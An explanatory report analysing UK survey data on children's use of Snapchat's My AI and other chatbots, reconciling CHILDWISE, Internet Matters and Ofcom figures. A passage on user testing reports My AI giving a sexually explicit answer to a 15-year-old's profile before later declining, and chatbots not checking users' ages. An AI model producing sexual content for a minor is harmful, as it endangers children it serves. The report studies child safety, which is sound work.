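Children aged 9 to 17 in the spring of 2025 had been about 7 to 15 in the summer of 2023. Those ages contain six years from CHILDWISE's 7-to-12 band, where 30% had used My AI, and three from its 13-to-17 band, where 72% had. By mid-2023, the share of these children who had already used My AI was therefore about

(6 × 30% + 3 × 72%) / 9 = 44%

Within the same group of children, the share who have ever used My AI can only rise, as more of them get Snapchat and try it. But only 31% said in 2025 that they had used it, 13 points below the earlier figure. Children who stopped using it cannot explain the gap, because an "ever used" figure still counts them. Chance could account for around four of the 13 points.

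The discrepancy is mostly among teenagers. Those aged 13 to 17 in 2025 were about 11 to 15 in 2023. At CHILDWISE's rates, 55% of them had used My AI by then, but in 2025 only 35% said they had. The 9- to 12-year-olds were about 7 to 10 in 2023, and few children that young would have had Snapchat, so the 25% figure for them is not obviously too low.

At the same rates, 53% of children aged 9 to 17 in 2023 would have used My AI, so the later figure of 31% is a fall of 22 points. Up to nine of those points could be a real fall, caused by teenagers growing out of the age group and being replaced by younger children, fewer of whom had used My AI. The other 13 must come from forgetting, chance or differences between the surveys.

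Children could plausibly have forgotten a few messages they sent to a chatbot two years earlier. CHILDWISE's figures may also have been too high, as they implied that about as many children had used My AI as used Snapchat. If this overestimate were the whole explanation, the share of all 7- to 17-year-olds who had used My AI in 2023 would fall from 51% to about 36%, still well above ChatGPT's 24%.

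Comparing the surveys' ChatGPT figures gives mixed evidence. About 18 months earlier, Internet Matters had found that 23% of children used ChatGPT, almost the same as CHILDWISE's figure. This suggests that the two organisations' samples were not very different, which makes forgetting the more likely explanation for the My AI figures.

Internet Matters' 2025 figures look low for ChatGPT as well as for My AI. In Ofcom's 2024 poll, 46% of 13- to 15-year-olds had used ChatGPT in the past year. Internet Matters' results imply that in 2025 the share of 13- to 17-year-olds who had ever used it was also 46%. Yet UK visits to ChatGPT rose from 368 million between January and August 2024 to 1.8 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Ofcom's *Online Nation Report 2025* (2025). Those visits come from people of all ages, but teenagers probably account for some of the increase. Forgetting and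 differences between the surveys probably both contributed to My AI's low figure.

For the same reason, Internet Matters' figure of 31% for My AI does not show that use had held steady since Ofcom's 2024 poll, which found 30%. Ofcom counted only children who had used My AI in the past year, while Internet Matters also counted those who had stopped before then. If use had held steady and the surveys were otherwise equivalent, Internet Matters' figure should have been higher by the share of children who had stopped.

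### Findings about chatbots in general

Some of the best-known figures from the Internet Matters report cover children who had used any chatbot, not only My AI. Of these children, 23% had asked a chatbot for advice, 35% said talking to one was like talking to a friend, and 12% said they used chatbots because they had no one else to speak to.

Of the 64% of children who had used a chatbot, only about half (31% of all children) had ever used My AI. The average user had tried 2.4 of the nine chatbots, so a child who asked for advice may well have asked ChatGPT rather than My AI. Internet Matters also found that eight in ten chatbot users used chatbots every week, but did not report weekly use for each one.

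The charts also give conflicting numbers of chatbot users. The chart of reasons for using chatbots has a base of 638 children, about 64% of the sample of 1,000. The chart comparing the reasons of vulnerable and other children has bases of 133 and 499, or 632 in total. But the chart on companionship has bases of 188 and 802, or 990 in total, which is nearly the whole sample, even though it is labelled as covering only children who had used a chatbot. The 35% who compared chatbots to a friend could therefore be about 220 children or almost 350. The figures for My AI do not have this problem, because the 188 vulnerable and 812 other children add up to the full sample.

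Internet Matters' figure of 64% is 14 points higher than Ofcom's finding that half of children aged 8 to 17 had used AI, although Internet Matters describes the two as in line. As in 2023, the survey that listed tools by name produced a much higher total than the one that asked a single question about AI.

In June 2025, Internet Matters also held four hour-long focus groups with 27 teenagers aged 13 to 17. One 15-year-old boy said he went to My AI when he had "a random question". The researchers chose teenagers who regularly used chatbots, so the groups illustrate how children use them but not how many do.

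### How My AI answered two invented children

The two profiles in the user testing were Elizabeth, aged 15, and Ben, aged 12, who gave his age as 14 when signing up. Each had a new email account and a refurbished phone. Every day, the researchers asked My AI, ChatGPT and Character.AI about schoolwork, bullying, body image, relationships and contact from strangers. A child counsellor helped them choose questions suited to each profile's age.

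My AI did not give specific sources for its answers about schoolwork, even when the researchers asked for them, so a child could not easily have checked whether the answers were right. It replied only that it had access to a broad range of information.

My AI declined to give specific advice on losing weight and told the user to look for reputable online resources, without naming any. When the researchers asked ChatGPT where to get help with restrictive eating, it linked to Childline, a British helpline for children. The published examples do not show whether the researchers asked My AI exactly the same question.

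My AI's answers about sex were inconsistent. When the researchers used the 15-year-old's profile to ask for advice about intimacy with a boyfriend, the chatbot gave a sexually explicit answer. They later repeated the question, and it declined to answer. After they reworded the question, it gave part of an answer and then said it would not go into detail. Two attempts show that the filter could fail, but are too few to show how often it did.

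None of the three chatbots checked the age that users entered, so Ben got in with a false age. On first use, My AI displayed a warning not to rely on its advice or share confidential information, but the researchers had trouble finding it again. Parents could block the chatbot but could not read their child's conversations with it or filter the topics.

Internet Matters calls the test results "indicative rather than representative" and lists several limits:

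- Two profiles cannot reflect the variety of children's backgrounds and habits.
- Adults typed the messages, and may not write as children do.
- Seventeen days may be too short to show how a chatbot changes over a longer relationship.
- The tests left out friends, moods and other circumstances that affect real conversations.
- New SIM cards and private browsing gave the chatbots less personal data than they would have about a real user.

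OpenAI updated ChatGPT at least seven times during the research, and My AI may also have changed since the summer of 2025. Internet Matters lists no limitations for its survey and gives no margins of error.

### After July 2025

Internet Matters' 31% appears to be the latest published figure for My AI use among UK children. Ofcom's *Online Nation* 2025, published on 10 December 2025, has no figure for My AI in its chapter on children. The chapter relies on device tracking instead of repeating the 2024 question about named AI tools, and the tracking cannot separate My AI from the rest of Snapchat. No 2026 edition appears to have come out by 5 December 2026.

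In Ofcom's tracking, only 9% of online children aged 8 to 14 visited ChatGPT in a four-week period between November 2024 and March 2025. But 39% of the 9- to 12-year-olds in the Internet Matters survey had used ChatGPT at some point, and most chatbot users of all ages in the survey said they used chatbots weekly. Some children may have used ChatGPT on devices that Ofcom did not track, but others probably used it less often than they said. Children may also have overstated their use of My AI, but there is no comparable tracking data to check this against.

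Gauth, an AI study app not on Internet Matters' list, reached 22% of 13- and 14-year-olds in the same four-week tracking. My AI ranked third among the nine chatbots listed, which do not include all the AI tools that children use.

Half of 8- to 17-year-olds said they used Snapchat in a survey from November and December 2025, a higher share than in the spring of that year, according to Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026). There are no newer figures for My AI, but if its use has fallen since the Internet Matters survey, a shrinking Snapchat audience is unlikely to be the reason.

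Ofcom's newer figures on AI combine all tools, so they don't show how many children were talking to My AI. In the same report, 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds, and 66% of those aged 16 and 17, had used AI for at least one activity. Of the children who had used AI, 11% had used it as someone to talk to or "as a friend". Ofcom's summary, *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), wrongly gives that 11% as a share of all children.

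The headline results of a survey for Safer Internet Day in February 2026 group AI tools by type instead of by name. According to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *Safer Internet Day 2026 Exec summary* (2026), 8- to 17-year-olds used voice assistants and AI in search engines most often, and 69% used voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri at least once a week.

My AI appears by name in Ofcom's *Children's Media Lives 2026 summary report* (2026), for which researchers interviewed 17 children between November 2025 and March 2026. A 15-year-old, called Amira in the report, asked My AI personal questions, including whether a sore throat or a pain in her side was serious. She used ChatGPT for homework and for making pictures with her friends. One child's account cannot show how common this is, but it confirms that at least some teenagers were still using My AI almost three years after its release.

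Amira may be unusual in using the two chatbots for different things. Ofcom reports that, with a couple of exceptions, the children rarely chose consciously between AI tools and treated them as more or less interchangeable. Children who pay little attention to which chatbot they are using may also struggle to remember its name when answering a survey. That would make the figures for individual chatbots less reliable than the totals, and could help explain why so few teenagers in 2025 said they had ever used My AI.
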